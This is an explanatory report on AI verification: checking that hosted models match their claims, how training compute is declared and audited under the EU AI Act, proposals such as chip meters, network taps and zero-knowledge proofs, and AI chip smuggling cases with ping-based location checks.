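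The method judges individual answers, so a host can't hide by cheating only occasionally. If a host uses a poor model in place of the named one for 20 per cent of requests, a checker who examines 20 answers at random has about a 99 per cent chance of including at least one answer from the poor model. The same check can help an honest host find its own mistakes. Anthropic's software once had a fault for weeks that stopped it from choosing the most likely words, so some answers to English questions contained Thai or Chinese characters.

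Token-DiFR requires no extra computation from the host, but the host has to use an agreed seed and disclose its settings. Without that cooperation, a checker can still send requests with the randomness turned off and compare the results, though the host might recognise these requests and handle them differently. The checker also needs the model's weights and enough hardware to run it.

### Checking a model whose weights are secret

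A customer of OpenAI or Anthropic can't rerun the model. *IMMACULATE* (2026) describes an alternative in which the host publishes a hash of its model. For every answer, the host logs about a kilobyte of data per token and gives the user a code that prevents the host from changing the log later. An auditor poses as an ordinary customer, receives an answer, then reveals herself and demands a mathematical proof that the logged calculations are close enough to those of the model whose hash the host published. The host can't prepare specially for the audit because it doesn't know which customer is the auditor.

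Proving every answer in this way would be far too slow. Ong and colleagues estimate that an earlier system would take about 23 days to prove a single 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion parameters. Researchers are trying to avoid this delay by checking only parts of the calculation. *TensorCommitments* (2026) reports an overhead for the host of 0.97 per cent of one pass through the model. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) extends sampled proofs to a model with 70 billion parameters, but warns that a record can still contain false calculations in the parts that nobody examined. Remote attestation is another option if the host has suitable hardware.

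A published hash could also link a safety test to the product. If SecureBio recorded the hash of the repaired GPT-6.2 Astra, a later audit could show whether customers were getting the same model. OpenAI would have to publish a new hash every time it changed the model, and SecureBio would have to decide which changes were large enough to require another test.

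## Training compute declared to regulators

Regulators have to decide which models need safety testing. Lawmakers often base this on *training compute*, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOPs, such as one addition or multiplication.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), a study by outside experts for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, explains why compute thresholds appeal to regulators. Models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable, and a developer can estimate a model's training compute before training starts, when there is no model to test. Compute is also expensive, so a threshold mostly affects wealthy companies. A 2024 estimate put the cost of reaching the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP at roughly $7 million.

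Training compute is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is. Better training methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability, and some models perform better by using more compute when they answer, which the training figure doesn't include. Erben and colleagues defend the threshold mainly as a filter for identifying the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

### What providers have to notify

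The EU's AI Act treats a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP as a possible *systemic risk* unless its provider successfully argues otherwise. The provider of such a model must evaluate it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The provider must also notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will.

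The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out how providers should report training compute. Providers should estimate the total before the main training run begins, because they have to reserve the chips by then anyway. In the notification, they give the figure to two significant digits, such as 2.3 × 10²⁵, and describe how they worked it out. The estimate should be accurate to within 30 per cent "in the providers' best judgement".

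The European Commission (2025) also lists what belongs in the total.

| Counts towards the total | Doesn't count |
|---|---|
| Operations that directly update the model | Safety tests and other evaluations |
| Generating private synthetic training data, including samples the developer threw away | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training other models whose weights went into this one | Training a "teacher" model whose answers this one learned to imitate |
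| | Failed experiments that only taught the staff something |

Excluding a teacher model's compute from the declared figure could matter a great deal. A company might spend 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP on a teacher and 0.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP on a smaller model that imitates it. The company could then accurately declare a figure below the threshold for the smaller model, although much of that model's ability came from the teacher.

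Providers of general-purpose models below the threshold don't have to notify the Commission, but they must record their training compute and show the record on request. Above or below the threshold, the regulator starts with a figure the provider declares. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the rules in the EU, the United States and the UK and found that none had set up an independent technical way to verify such figures.

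### The threshold and the AI Office in 2026

The threshold dates from 2023, and developers have since used far more compute. According to Ansari, the compute used for frontier models has doubled about every six months. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. But in April, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that the Commission hadn't committed to a change, although tens of models were likely to pass 10²⁵ in the coming months. The threshold was still in force in June, according to *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang).

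The larger change in 2026 was in enforcement. The duty to notify began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission couldn't fine anyone for ignoring it until 2 August 2026, when it gained its full powers, including demanding information and withdrawing a model from the market. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical discussions with providers as the "first tool of choice", with the formal powers in reserve.

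The AI Office has begun to use those powers. Mätzler reports that its first formal requests for information, in August, included additional questions for providers of models with systemic risk. In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

Parliament and the member states also amended the AI Act in 2026, through a law called the Digital Omnibus. AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator, notes that the law changed the AI Office's powers over finished AI systems built on a provider's own model. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, written during the negotiations, concluded that delaying other rules wouldn't directly affect the Office's powers over model providers.

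Staffing may be a tighter limit. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the evaluation unit had 36 people just before enforcement began. Lawfare cites a report that recommends at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models.

### Two ways to calculate the figure

The European Commission accepts any sound method and describes two. The first uses the size of the model and of its training data:

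compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train a language model on one token. Processing the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

Meta's technical report on Llama 3.1 405B, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), gives 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens:

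6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) = 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is nearly four times the EU threshold. The short formula omits some of the computation used to relate distant words to one another, which grows with the length of the text. Erben and colleagues compared it with a detailed calculation for the same model, which gave 4.06 × 10²⁵, so the short formula was only about 6 per cent too low.

In *mixture-of-experts* models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, only the active parameters count in the formula. Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters but uses about 32 billion per token, so counting the total would overstate its training compute by a factor of about 31.

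The second method starts from the hardware:

compute = chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

*Utilisation* is the share of a chip's theoretical top speed that the training program achieves. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another, so utilisation is typically between 20 and 60 per cent.

Meta trained the model on up to 16,384 NVIDIA H100 chips. Its model card gives 30.84 million chip-hours, which is equivalent to running all of them for 78 days, or 6.78 million seconds. Each chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, and Meta reported a utilisation of about 41 per cent with 16,384 chips:

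16,384 × (6.78 × 10⁶) × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.41 = 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The result is 19 per cent above the first estimate. Some of the difference may come from hours when the chips stood idle after a fault, because the 41 per cent figure is for speed during normal training. A developer could honestly declare either estimate, and the difference is within the Commission's margin.

Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware method for regulation because it doesn't require a company to reveal its model's design or the size of its dataset. It also works for any training technique, as long as the company controls the chips. But it can't separate two jobs that share a chip, and its result depends on which peak speed the company uses. Many chips run about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so a company that trained in 8 bits but multiplied its utilisation by the 16-bit peak would declare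 about half the true figure.

### Checking a declared figure

The simplest check is to compare the provider's two estimates. Erben and colleagues would treat a difference of more than a factor of ten as evidence of a breach. They set the limit that high because honest estimates can differ by a factor of two when some inputs are guesses.

A developer that cheats carefully can stay well within that limit. If Fernhill trains a successor to Wren with 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and wants to declare a figure below the threshold, it needs to change only two numbers in its records.

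| | What happened | What Fernhill declares |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 200 billion | 200 billion |
| Training tokens | 15 trillion | 7.9 trillion |
| Estimate from the model | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 0.95 × 10²⁵ |
| Chips and time | 10,000 H100s for 53 days | 10,000 H100s for 53 days |
| Utilisation | 40% | 21% |
| Estimate from the hardware | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 0.95 × 10²⁵ |

The two declared estimates agree exactly. Even if an official somehow arrived at 1.8 × 10²⁵ independently, this would be 1.9 times Fernhill's figure of 0.95 × 10²⁵, and honest estimates can also differ by that much. The declaration breaks the rules, since a 30 per cent margin around Fernhill's figure reaches only about 1.2 × 10²⁵, but proving the breach would require better evidence.

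*Cloud providers' records* could supply some of this information. Companies that rent out chips already know how many each customer used, for how long, and how they were connected, because they need this for billing. In Fernhill's case, accurate records would show 10,000 chips and 53 days, as declared. At the usual range of utilisation, those chips could have done between 0.9 × 10²⁵ and 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations, so the records alone wouldn't show whether the model crossed the threshold. More detailed measurements, such as the data traffic between chips, could narrow the range.

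The Commission may have difficulty getting the records because about three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe, so it would need help from other governments or the companies' consent. Erben and colleagues suggest that providers could volunteer the records as proof of compliance. Such records are less independent as evidence if the developer and the cloud company are closely linked, and several large developers train on machines they own.

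An official could also estimate the chip-hours from the energy the training used, which providers have to document. This might expose a company that declared only half its chips, but not Fernhill, which declared all of its chips. The energy figure may also come from the provider, unless the official can get it from the electricity company.

Another method estimates training compute from the model's performance. Researchers have found that a language model's errors in predicting text fall fairly smoothly as its size, data and compute increase. Erben and colleagues suggest using this relationship to spot-check models that are supposedly far below the threshold. The method seems too imprecise to distinguish 0.95 from 1.8, because a company with better data or methods can reach the same performance with less compute.

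*Whistleblowers* could give regulators the true figures directly. Someone at Fernhill knows that the training data contained 15 trillion tokens, and an employee of the cloud company may have seen the true utilisation. EU law protects people from retaliation if they report breaches of the AI Act. But a company can limit how many employees see both the true figures and the declaration.

### Runs that nobody declares

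All these checks depend on the regulator knowing that a model exists, and a company could train one without telling anyone. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that the AI Act may still apply to models a company keeps for internal use and never releases.

To find undeclared training runs, a regulator has to look for the computers used. It could require cloud companies to identify their largest customers, much as banks must identify customers to prevent money laundering. Ansari describes a proposal in which providers add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of a threshold, without looking at the customer's data. A customer could avoid the warning by dividing the work among several providers, unless the providers compare records.

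Companies with their own data centres would need a different rule. A US executive order of 2023, revoked in January 2025, required owners to report clusters with a peak speed above 10²⁰ operations per second, equal to about 100,000 H100s. This limit would be far too high for enforcing the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, which a cluster a tenth of that size would reach in 29 days at 40 per cent utilisation.

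Satellite images, infrared cameras and electricity records can reveal large computing centres that their owners haven't reported. They can't easily show what the computers are doing, since weather simulation also uses a lot of power for long periods. Ansari found no published study of how often power-based detection of AI training raises false alarms. Programs that also examine network traffic and chip activity have recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, but this was in cooperative data centres where nobody was trying to disguise the training.

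### Rerunning parts of the training

Checking the computation itself would provide much stronger evidence. Yonadav Shavit proposed an early and influential scheme in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), named after a language model. In outline, it works like this:

1. From time to time, built-in software in each AI chip computes a hash of the model weights in the chip's memory and stores it.
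2. The developer keeps a full record of its training runs, including the data, the program and regular snapshots of the unfinished model.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random and read the stored hashes. For each one, the developer has to produce a training run that explains it.
4. The inspectors rerun random segments of it on a computer that both sides trust and compare the results with the snapshots.

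The last step resembles the proof-of-training-data method, except that inspectors use it to find out how much training took place. Suppose Fernhill's record has 1,000 segments, 50 of which omit some training. If inspectors rerun 60 randomly chosen segments, they have about a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one of the 50.

Fernhill would do better to hide all the missing training in a single gap. The same 60 reruns would then have only a 6 per cent chance of finding it. Inspectors could counter this by always rerunning the segments in which the model changed most. They would also need evidence that the first snapshot had random weights, because otherwise Fernhill could begin its record with a partly trained model.

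Rerunning 60 of 1,000 segments repeats 6 per cent of the training. With 10,000 shorter segments, 60 reruns would repeat only 0.6 per cent, but the developer would have to keep ten times as many snapshots. One snapshot of a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B takes up about 810 gigabytes, so 10,000 would take up about 8.1 million gigabytes, not counting the other data needed to resume training.

A rerun would also expose the false utilisation figure. If Fernhill's chips process tokens almost twice as fast in the rerun as its record implies, the company would have to explain what the chips were doing for the rest of the 53 days. Inspectors would need to control the test, since Fernhill could deliberately slow it down.

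A regulator could try reruns now with a cooperative company, though differences in how chips round numbers would cause difficulty. Shavit's full scheme is much further away. Erben and colleagues note that the technology isn't available and that introducing it everywhere would take a joint effort by governments, chipmakers, cloud companies and AI developers.

### Recording the network traffic

When thousands of chips train one model, they constantly exchange results over cables. A device attached to those cables could record what the chips are doing without any change to the chips. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, builds a plan around this idea. The paper is a 2026 working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, and it imagines an agreement between rivals such as the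 United States and China:

1. Recording devices, known as *network taps*, copy the traffic between servers and compute hashes of it. The other side's inspectors receive only signed hashes, while the data centre's owner keeps the traffic itself.
2. Later, the inspectors choose some of the hashes at random. The owner has to load the matching data into a secure set of computers with no outside connection.
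3. Those computers repeat the work and check whether it would have produced the recorded traffic.
4. They release only an answer in a form that both sides agreed beforehand, for example whether the work belonged to a declared training run.

The taps commit the owner to a record before the inspectors choose their sample, so the owner can't invent a cleaner history afterwards. If one in every 1,000 pieces of work broke the agreement and inspectors checked 5,000 at random, they would have a 99.3 per cent chance of finding at least one violation. Cankaya argues that this is enough against a state that wants to keep its cheating secret, since one discovery would expose it.

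Cankaya doubts that knowing the total FLOP would be enough to enforce an agreement against covert AI development, and wants evidence that identifies each piece of work. The plan's equipment could later be used to enforce different rules, such as a ban on certain uses. But it would screen millions of pieces of work a day, so even one false alarm in a million would mean several a day. A fault in a chip can look like cheating, so the two sides would need an agreed procedure for distinguishing faults from cheating.

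Cankaya wants the added equipment to cost less than 10 per cent as much as the computers it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent. It should use parts that manufacturers already make and take weeks or months to install. These are targets for a system that nobody has built. The plan also requires guards or cameras, checks on everyone who enters, and sensors for hidden radio signals, so a data centre's owner would notice it every day.

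### Proving the total without showing the model

Zero-knowledge proofs would keep the model and data secret, but they have been far too slow for this purpose. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate from Baker and colleagues that existing methods would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000. The design Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues published in June 2026 would add an estimated 2 to 10 per cent to the developer's training costs.

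Most of the saving comes from proving samples of the work instead of all of it:

1. Before training, the developer publishes a hash that commits it to a dataset, a starting model and a training procedure. It can add a limit, such as 10²⁵ FLOP.
2. During training, the chips compute hashes of selected intermediate results at every step. A network tap records hashes of the traffic between servers, so that the developer can't make up results for work it never did.
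3. The auditor picks a step and some of the numbers calculated in it. The developer repeats the step and produces a proof that those numbers follow from the declared procedure and match the earlier hashes.
4. Each proof carries a running total of the FLOP so far. The developer can't produce a valid proof for a step that would take the total over the declared limit.

The auditor would check 4,605 numbers in each large calculation. If 1 per cent of the numbers were wrong, the chance of missing all of them would be 0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵, or about 10⁻²⁰. If 0.1 per cent were wrong, the auditor would still have about a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one.

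The added costs come mainly from making the chips produce exactly the same numbers each time, so that a repeated step matches the original. The table uses a training run the size of Llama 3.1 405B and a budget of $100 million.

| Added work | Estimated cost | Share of training cost |
|---|---|---|
| Making calculations repeatable | $1.6–8.2 million | 1.6–8.2% |
| Computing hashes during training | $0.5–1.5 million | 0.5–1.5% |
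| Storing recent snapshots | Negligible | Less than 0.1% |

The estimate for repeatable calculations comes from tests with a much smaller model on eight chips and assumes a fairly simple way of dividing the work. Large developers often split individual calculations between chips as well, and making those repeatable currently reduces the communication speed between the chips by 64 to 89 per cent. The table leaves out the auditor's checks, which the paper puts at a fraction of a per cent of the training budget.

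Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think a deployable proof of concept is possible in about 36 months, but they list 13 unsolved problems. The riskiest is proving the part of training that adjusts the model, for a model with at least a million parameters. Earlier systems did this for larger models, but they replaced the chips' actual arithmetic with a simplified version. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues concede that failing to solve this problem would force a redesign.

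The design also doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, training spread over several data centres, or the reinforcement learning that developers increasingly use after the main training run, so it would miss part of the total that the EU wants providers to declare. A proof that one run stayed below 10²⁵ FLOP also gives no information about a second run on other machines.

### Putting a meter in the chip

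A chip could also count its own operations, as an electricity meter counts kilowatt-hours. Ansari compares three designs:

- *Existing counters.* NVIDIA's H100 already counts operations so that engineers can find faults. Adapting these counters would be the cheapest option, but the chip's built-in software can read and control them, so a determined owner might falsify the count.
- *Many small locks.* Designers would scatter thousands of tiny security circuits across the chip. Each would hold an allowance that shrinks with use and would block the chip when the allowance runs out. With 10,000 circuits of 40,000 transistors each, they would take up 0.5 per cent of an H100's 80 billion transistors. An attacker would have to defeat a great many of them, but each one would be physically exposed.
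- *A supervising processor.* A second processor, sealed in a tamper-proof case with the AI chip, would watch every instruction and all the data going in and out. It would be easier to protect, but one successful attack would defeat the whole system. Nobody has published how much it would slow the chip down.

Ansari cites an estimate that leading chipmakers would need 18 months to four years to develop such meters, and that it would then take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect specialised verification chips to take six to ten years.

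A count of a chip's operations wouldn't be enough to enforce the EU's training compute threshold. Chips do the same kinds of arithmetic when training a model as when running one to answer customers' questions, so a regulator would also need to know which operations belonged to which job.

### Whether anyone has to trust the chips

The proposals differ most over whether the two sides can rely on the same chip. Cankaya assumes they can't. A government could secretly force its own chipmakers to build in a weakness, and no inspection of a finished chip can rule this out. In the MIRI plan, each side therefore relies only on chips made in its own country, and several simple devices from different suppliers check one another's results.

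Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues share the worry about depending on a handful of manufacturers, but they would accept that early users could record traffic with network cards that sign their own reports, as in attestation, and switch later to taps owned by the auditor. The taps can't capture traffic between chips inside the same server, so the design may still need a protected area in the chips to cover that traffic.

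Ansari is more willing to rely on hardware. The paper argues that a meter, like a nuclear inspector's seal, only has to reveal tampering, not prevent it. It suggests that regulators use the existing counters with cooperative companies and the sealed processor where the stakes are higher.

| Method | Added cost | State of development | Does it need trusted chips? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerunning segments, with hashes stored by the chips | About the share of training repeated, plus storage | Reruns possible with cooperation; chip software not available | Yes |
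| Recording network traffic | Target: under 10% of hardware cost | Working draft; installation in weeks or months is a goal | No chip that both sides must trust |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Estimated 2–10% of training cost | Proof of concept in about 3 years, if research succeeds | Partly, in early versions |
| Meters in new chips | Under 1% of chip area in one design; effect on speed unknown | About 5½ to 8 years until widespread | Yes |

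Much of this disagreement arises because the designers have different opponents in mind. The Commission could reasonably trust NVIDIA's counters more than Fernhill's spreadsheet, though it would still need to stop Fernhill from altering the counters. China would have little reason to trust an American chip's record of American training runs.

The metering option also depends on a few companies making nearly all advanced AI chips, so that governments can require those companies to build in the meters. Ansari warns that this concentration may not last much longer than the years needed to develop the new chips and bring them into wide use.

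## Export papers and labels on AI chips

Meters, network taps and reruns can only measure chips that inspectors know about. The United States has restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips to China since 2022. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the restrictions and relies heavily on what exporters write down.

### What the exporter writes down

The paperwork for a shipment of AI servers contains three main statements:

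1. *The classification.* The exporter finds its product on a government list and gives the matching number. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* lists 3A090 and 4A090 as the numbers for high-performance AI chips. The number and the destination largely determine whether the exporter needs a licence.
2. *The end user.* The seller asks the buyer who will use the servers and for what purpose, sometimes in a signed certificate.
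3. *The shipping declaration.* The exporter or its shipping agent files an electronic form with a description of the goods, their value, the recipient and the country of destination.

A seller can compare the buyer's name with lists of restricted companies, and a computer can reject a form with a missing entry, but neither check involves looking in the crate. Officers can open a crate at the port, and BIS can send someone to the buyer's address after delivery, but only for some shipments. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* quotes Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, as saying that BIS has "no reliable way" to know where chips end up after the first export.

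A sale between two companies inside the United States needs no export papers. A smuggler can therefore buy chips there by lying to the seller about who will use them, then lie to customs about what is in the box.

### The SANDKYAN chips

In December 2025, US prosecutors announced that they had broken up an AI chip smuggling ring. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, a Texas businessman, Alan Hao Hsu, and his company Hao Global had pleaded guilty in October. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. They falsified the shipping papers to hide what the goods were and who would receive them. More than $50 million in funding for the scheme came from China.

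The Wire China reconstructed the purchases from court documents. Hsu bought the chips from the computer maker Lenovo. In the first deal, he paid $10.8 million for 60 circuit boards, each designed to hold up to eight chips. He told Lenovo's compliance staff that the end user was American, but the real buyer was in Shenzhen. A courier collected the boards in North Carolina and flew them from New York to Singapore and then Hong Kong.

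For a second order, worth $55.6 million, Hsu named an AI company in Thailand as the end user. BIS agents detained the first 32 boards in Atlanta in February 2025. Lenovo says it made an ordinary domestic sale to a customer who had falsified his identity and paperwork. The court documents don't suggest that Lenovo took part in the scheme.

Prosecutors allege that the ring then had workers in warehouses around New York cover Nvidia's name and barcodes with labels for an invented brand, "SANDKYAN", and that the shipping papers described the goods as "adapters" bound for Canada. They accuse Fanyue Gong, who owns a New York technology company, of directing this work through a group chat. They accuse Benlin Yuan, who heads an IT company in Virginia, of recruiting people to inspect the relabelled chips for a Hong Kong logistics company and agreeing to tell the inspectors not to mention China. Both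 men have pleaded not guilty.

If the allegations are right, an official who compared the papers with the labels would have found nothing to connect the goods with Nvidia. To find the connection, someone would have had to open a box and recognise the boards.

The relabelling came to light in early May 2025, when agents received a tip about pallets of Nvidia chips in a New Jersey warehouse. They sent an undercover agent, then quietly removed the chips. The smugglers apparently thought that thieves had taken them, and someone linked to the Hong Kong company offered the undercover agent a $1 million ransom. Before paying, the company had inspectors open the SANDKYAN boxes and compare the contents with photographs of Nvidia products to confirm that the goods were genuine. Federal investigators watched the inspection on surveillance cameras.

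Hsu faced up to ten years in prison at a sentencing set for 18 February 2026. Gong and Yuan were awaiting a jury trial in Houston in early 2026.

Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Announces Shutdown of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025) notes that President Trump said on the day of the announcement that he would allow H200 sales to approved Chinese customers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) reports that new licensing rules opened the way for these sales in January.

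Tips may become more common. In May 2026 the Senate passed a bill to reward people who report illegal exports, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026).

### Dummy servers for the inspectors

In a much larger case, inspectors did visit the buyer. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes an indictment unsealed in March 2026 against Yih-Shyan Liaw, Ruei-Tsang Chang and Ting-Wei Sun. It doesn't name the American manufacturer whose servers they allegedly diverted, but Supermicro's *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) confirms that Liaw was a senior vice president and board member at Supermicro and that Chang was a sales manager. The company is not a defendant.

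According to the indictment, the scheme worked like this:

1. A company in Southeast Asia ordered about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, with false documents naming itself as the end user.
2. A logistics firm repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. At least $510 million worth went there between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.
3. The defendants filled the buyer's storage sites with thousands of dummies, which were non-working replicas of the servers.
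4. In August 2025 the manufacturer audited a warehouse containing some of the dummies.
5. Before a later inspection by the Commerce Department, Sun and a broker used a hair dryer to remove labels and serial-number stickers and attach them to the dummies and their boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded them.

Patel (2026) reports in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* that Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October to charges including obstruction of justice. Liaw pleaded not guilty, and the court moved his trial to March 2027. Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges. On 8 December, prosecutors added a defendant, Shuwei Shao, according to the Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). They also alleged that the defendants had diverted technology on behalf of Megaspeed,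 a Singapore-based company, and its customers.

An inspector who visits the warehouse but only counts boxes and reads stickers is still checking labels. A better test is to switch on some of the servers and have their chips sign a fresh random number, as in attestation, because a replica has no key to sign with.

The inspector would need to test only a small random sample. But a server with eight of these chips can draw around 10 kilowatts, so she might have to take the sample somewhere with a better power supply than a warehouse.

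### What a visit costs

In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Avellar calls on-site inspections effective but labour-intensive and costly, and recommends them mainly for high-risk exports. The administration has requested $450 million for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in fiscal year 2027, which would have to cover all its work on every controlled product.

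Suppose a visit by two inspectors costs roughly $15,000 including travel. Visiting 1,000 sites once a year would then cost $15 million, or about 3 per cent of that budget. Finding enough inspectors may be harder than finding the money, and owners would have plenty of time to move the chips between yearly visits.

Accredited private auditors could do some of the visits, but no accreditation system exists yet. An auditor could also direct a tour of the data centre over video, which is cheaper than a visit but easier to stage. Avellar warns that a cheat could use AI to generate the video.

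Harapan Daily's *U.S. embeds location tracking devices in AI chip shipments* reports that US authorities have also hidden trackers in some shipments already under suspicion. A tracker in the packaging shows where the box went, which would help little if someone had moved the servers to another box.

### Timing a chip's reply

A cheaper way to check on many chips is to measure how quickly they answer a message. Engineers call this *delay-based* or *ping-based* location verification:

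1. A trusted organisation sets up *landmark servers*, which are computers at known locations.
2. A landmark server sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
3. The chip signs the number with its built-in secret key and sends it back.
4. The landmark server stops the clock, checks the signature and works out how far away the chip could be.

No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond in a vacuum and 200 in optical fibre. If a reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the message took at most 5 milliseconds each way. The chip is therefore within 5 × 200 = 1,000 km of the sender if the signal travelled by fibre. Radio signals travel through air at almost the full speed of light, so the limit for any kind of link is 5 × 300 = 1,500 km.

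| Time until the reply | Greatest distance by fibre | Greatest distance by any link |
|---|---|---|
| 1 millisecond | 100 km | 150 km |
| 10 milliseconds | 1,000 km | 1,500 km |
| 20 milliseconds | 2,000 km | 3,000 km |

Suppose a company declares that its chips are in Kuala Lumpur, and the landmark server is there too. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is about 1,900 km away, so a reply within 10 milliseconds rules out Hainan and the mainland. If the declared location and the server were instead in Hanoi, less than 150 km from the Chinese border, even a reply within 1 millisecond would not quite rule out China.

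Someone hiding a chip's location can delay its reply but can't make it travel faster than light. Placing a relay next to the landmark server doesn't help, because the relay has no key and must wait for the chip to answer. Supporters of the method argue in the Washington Examiner that added delay only enlarges the area where the chip might be, which looks suspicious.

But a reply can also be slow when the chip is where it was declared to be, because cables rarely run straight, networks get congested, and the chip needs time to sign. If signing takes 4 milliseconds, the chip will seem up to 400 km farther away by fibre than it is. A slow reply is therefore only a reason to investigate, though a fast one is still good evidence that the chip is nearby.

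Even a fast reply doesn't show which building the chip is in, who owns it or who is using it. A Chinese company could rent the Kuala Lumpur chips over the internet, which is why the Commerce Department announced a separate rule on remote access in November 2026. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) also warns that anyone who extracted a chip's key could fake its location.

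The other main weakness is that a chip can't respond while it is switched off. Avellar notes that the method offers little visibility during shipping and warehousing, and the Supermicro defendants allegedly put their dummies in a warehouse. A regulator could partly close this gap by requiring chips to start responding within, say, 90 days of delivery and sending an inspector to look for any that don't.

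IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimates that a basic software scheme would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites another IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. A demonstration with H100 chips used ordinary Google cloud servers, so existing computers might serve as some of the landmarks. These sums are all small compared with the $160 million worth of chips in Hsu's case.

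*Tracking AI Chips*, a later assessment published in September 2026 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, is more cautious and describes the cost as "feasible but non-trivial". It concludes that timed replies, with physical inspections to follow up leads, would be the most robust feasible approach, but that their significant shortcomings have received too little attention. It also recommends that a certified third party run the landmark servers, to avoid conflicts of interest.

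### The Chip Security Act

Members of both houses of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make such checks compulsory. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March 2026, a week after the Supermicro indictment. The vote was 42 to 0, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*. In July, the Office of Sen. Jim Banks' *Tech* (2026) reported that senators planned to include the act in the annual defence bill. It was still one of three chip bills under consideration for inclusion in mid-November, and it had not become law by early December.

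Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), offered in June by the act's sponsor in the House, shows what it might require. Within a year of the law's passage, the Commerce Department would have to demand a "chip security mechanism" for exported AI data-centre chips. Several things would count as one:

- regular audits or inventories at the approved site
- regular statements from an American company, or another that the department considers reliable, that all its chips are accounted for
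- timed replies to a trusted landmark server

The statements are declarations, and an American company that relied on them would have to add another by certifying that it keeps continuous and secure control of the chips, though the department would have to be satisfied that this certification was verifiable. This arrangement may be good enough for a large American cloud company with its own data centres. The department could also verify a chip's location and owner itself, and keep a register of where every exported chip is and who uses it.

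The amendment would not direct the department to apply these requirements to chips inside the United States. Hsu bought his chips there, so he might have received them without any location check. The department could also waive the requirements if they unduly burdened American competitiveness and certain other conditions were met.

### Nvidia's software and the objections

Nvidia already has a tool, Fleet Intelligence, that could do part of this work. The company announced it in December 2025 as an optional service for customers who want to monitor their chips. *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (IANS, 1 December 2026) reported that Nvidia would require non-American "neoclouds", cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, to use it. The software verifies the identity and location of their chips for audits by BIS.

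In 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips. But on 3 December 2026 he told a Senate committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing them, according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026). In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he described Fleet Intelligence as a way to detect and prevent smuggling, but added that no company can stop it alone.

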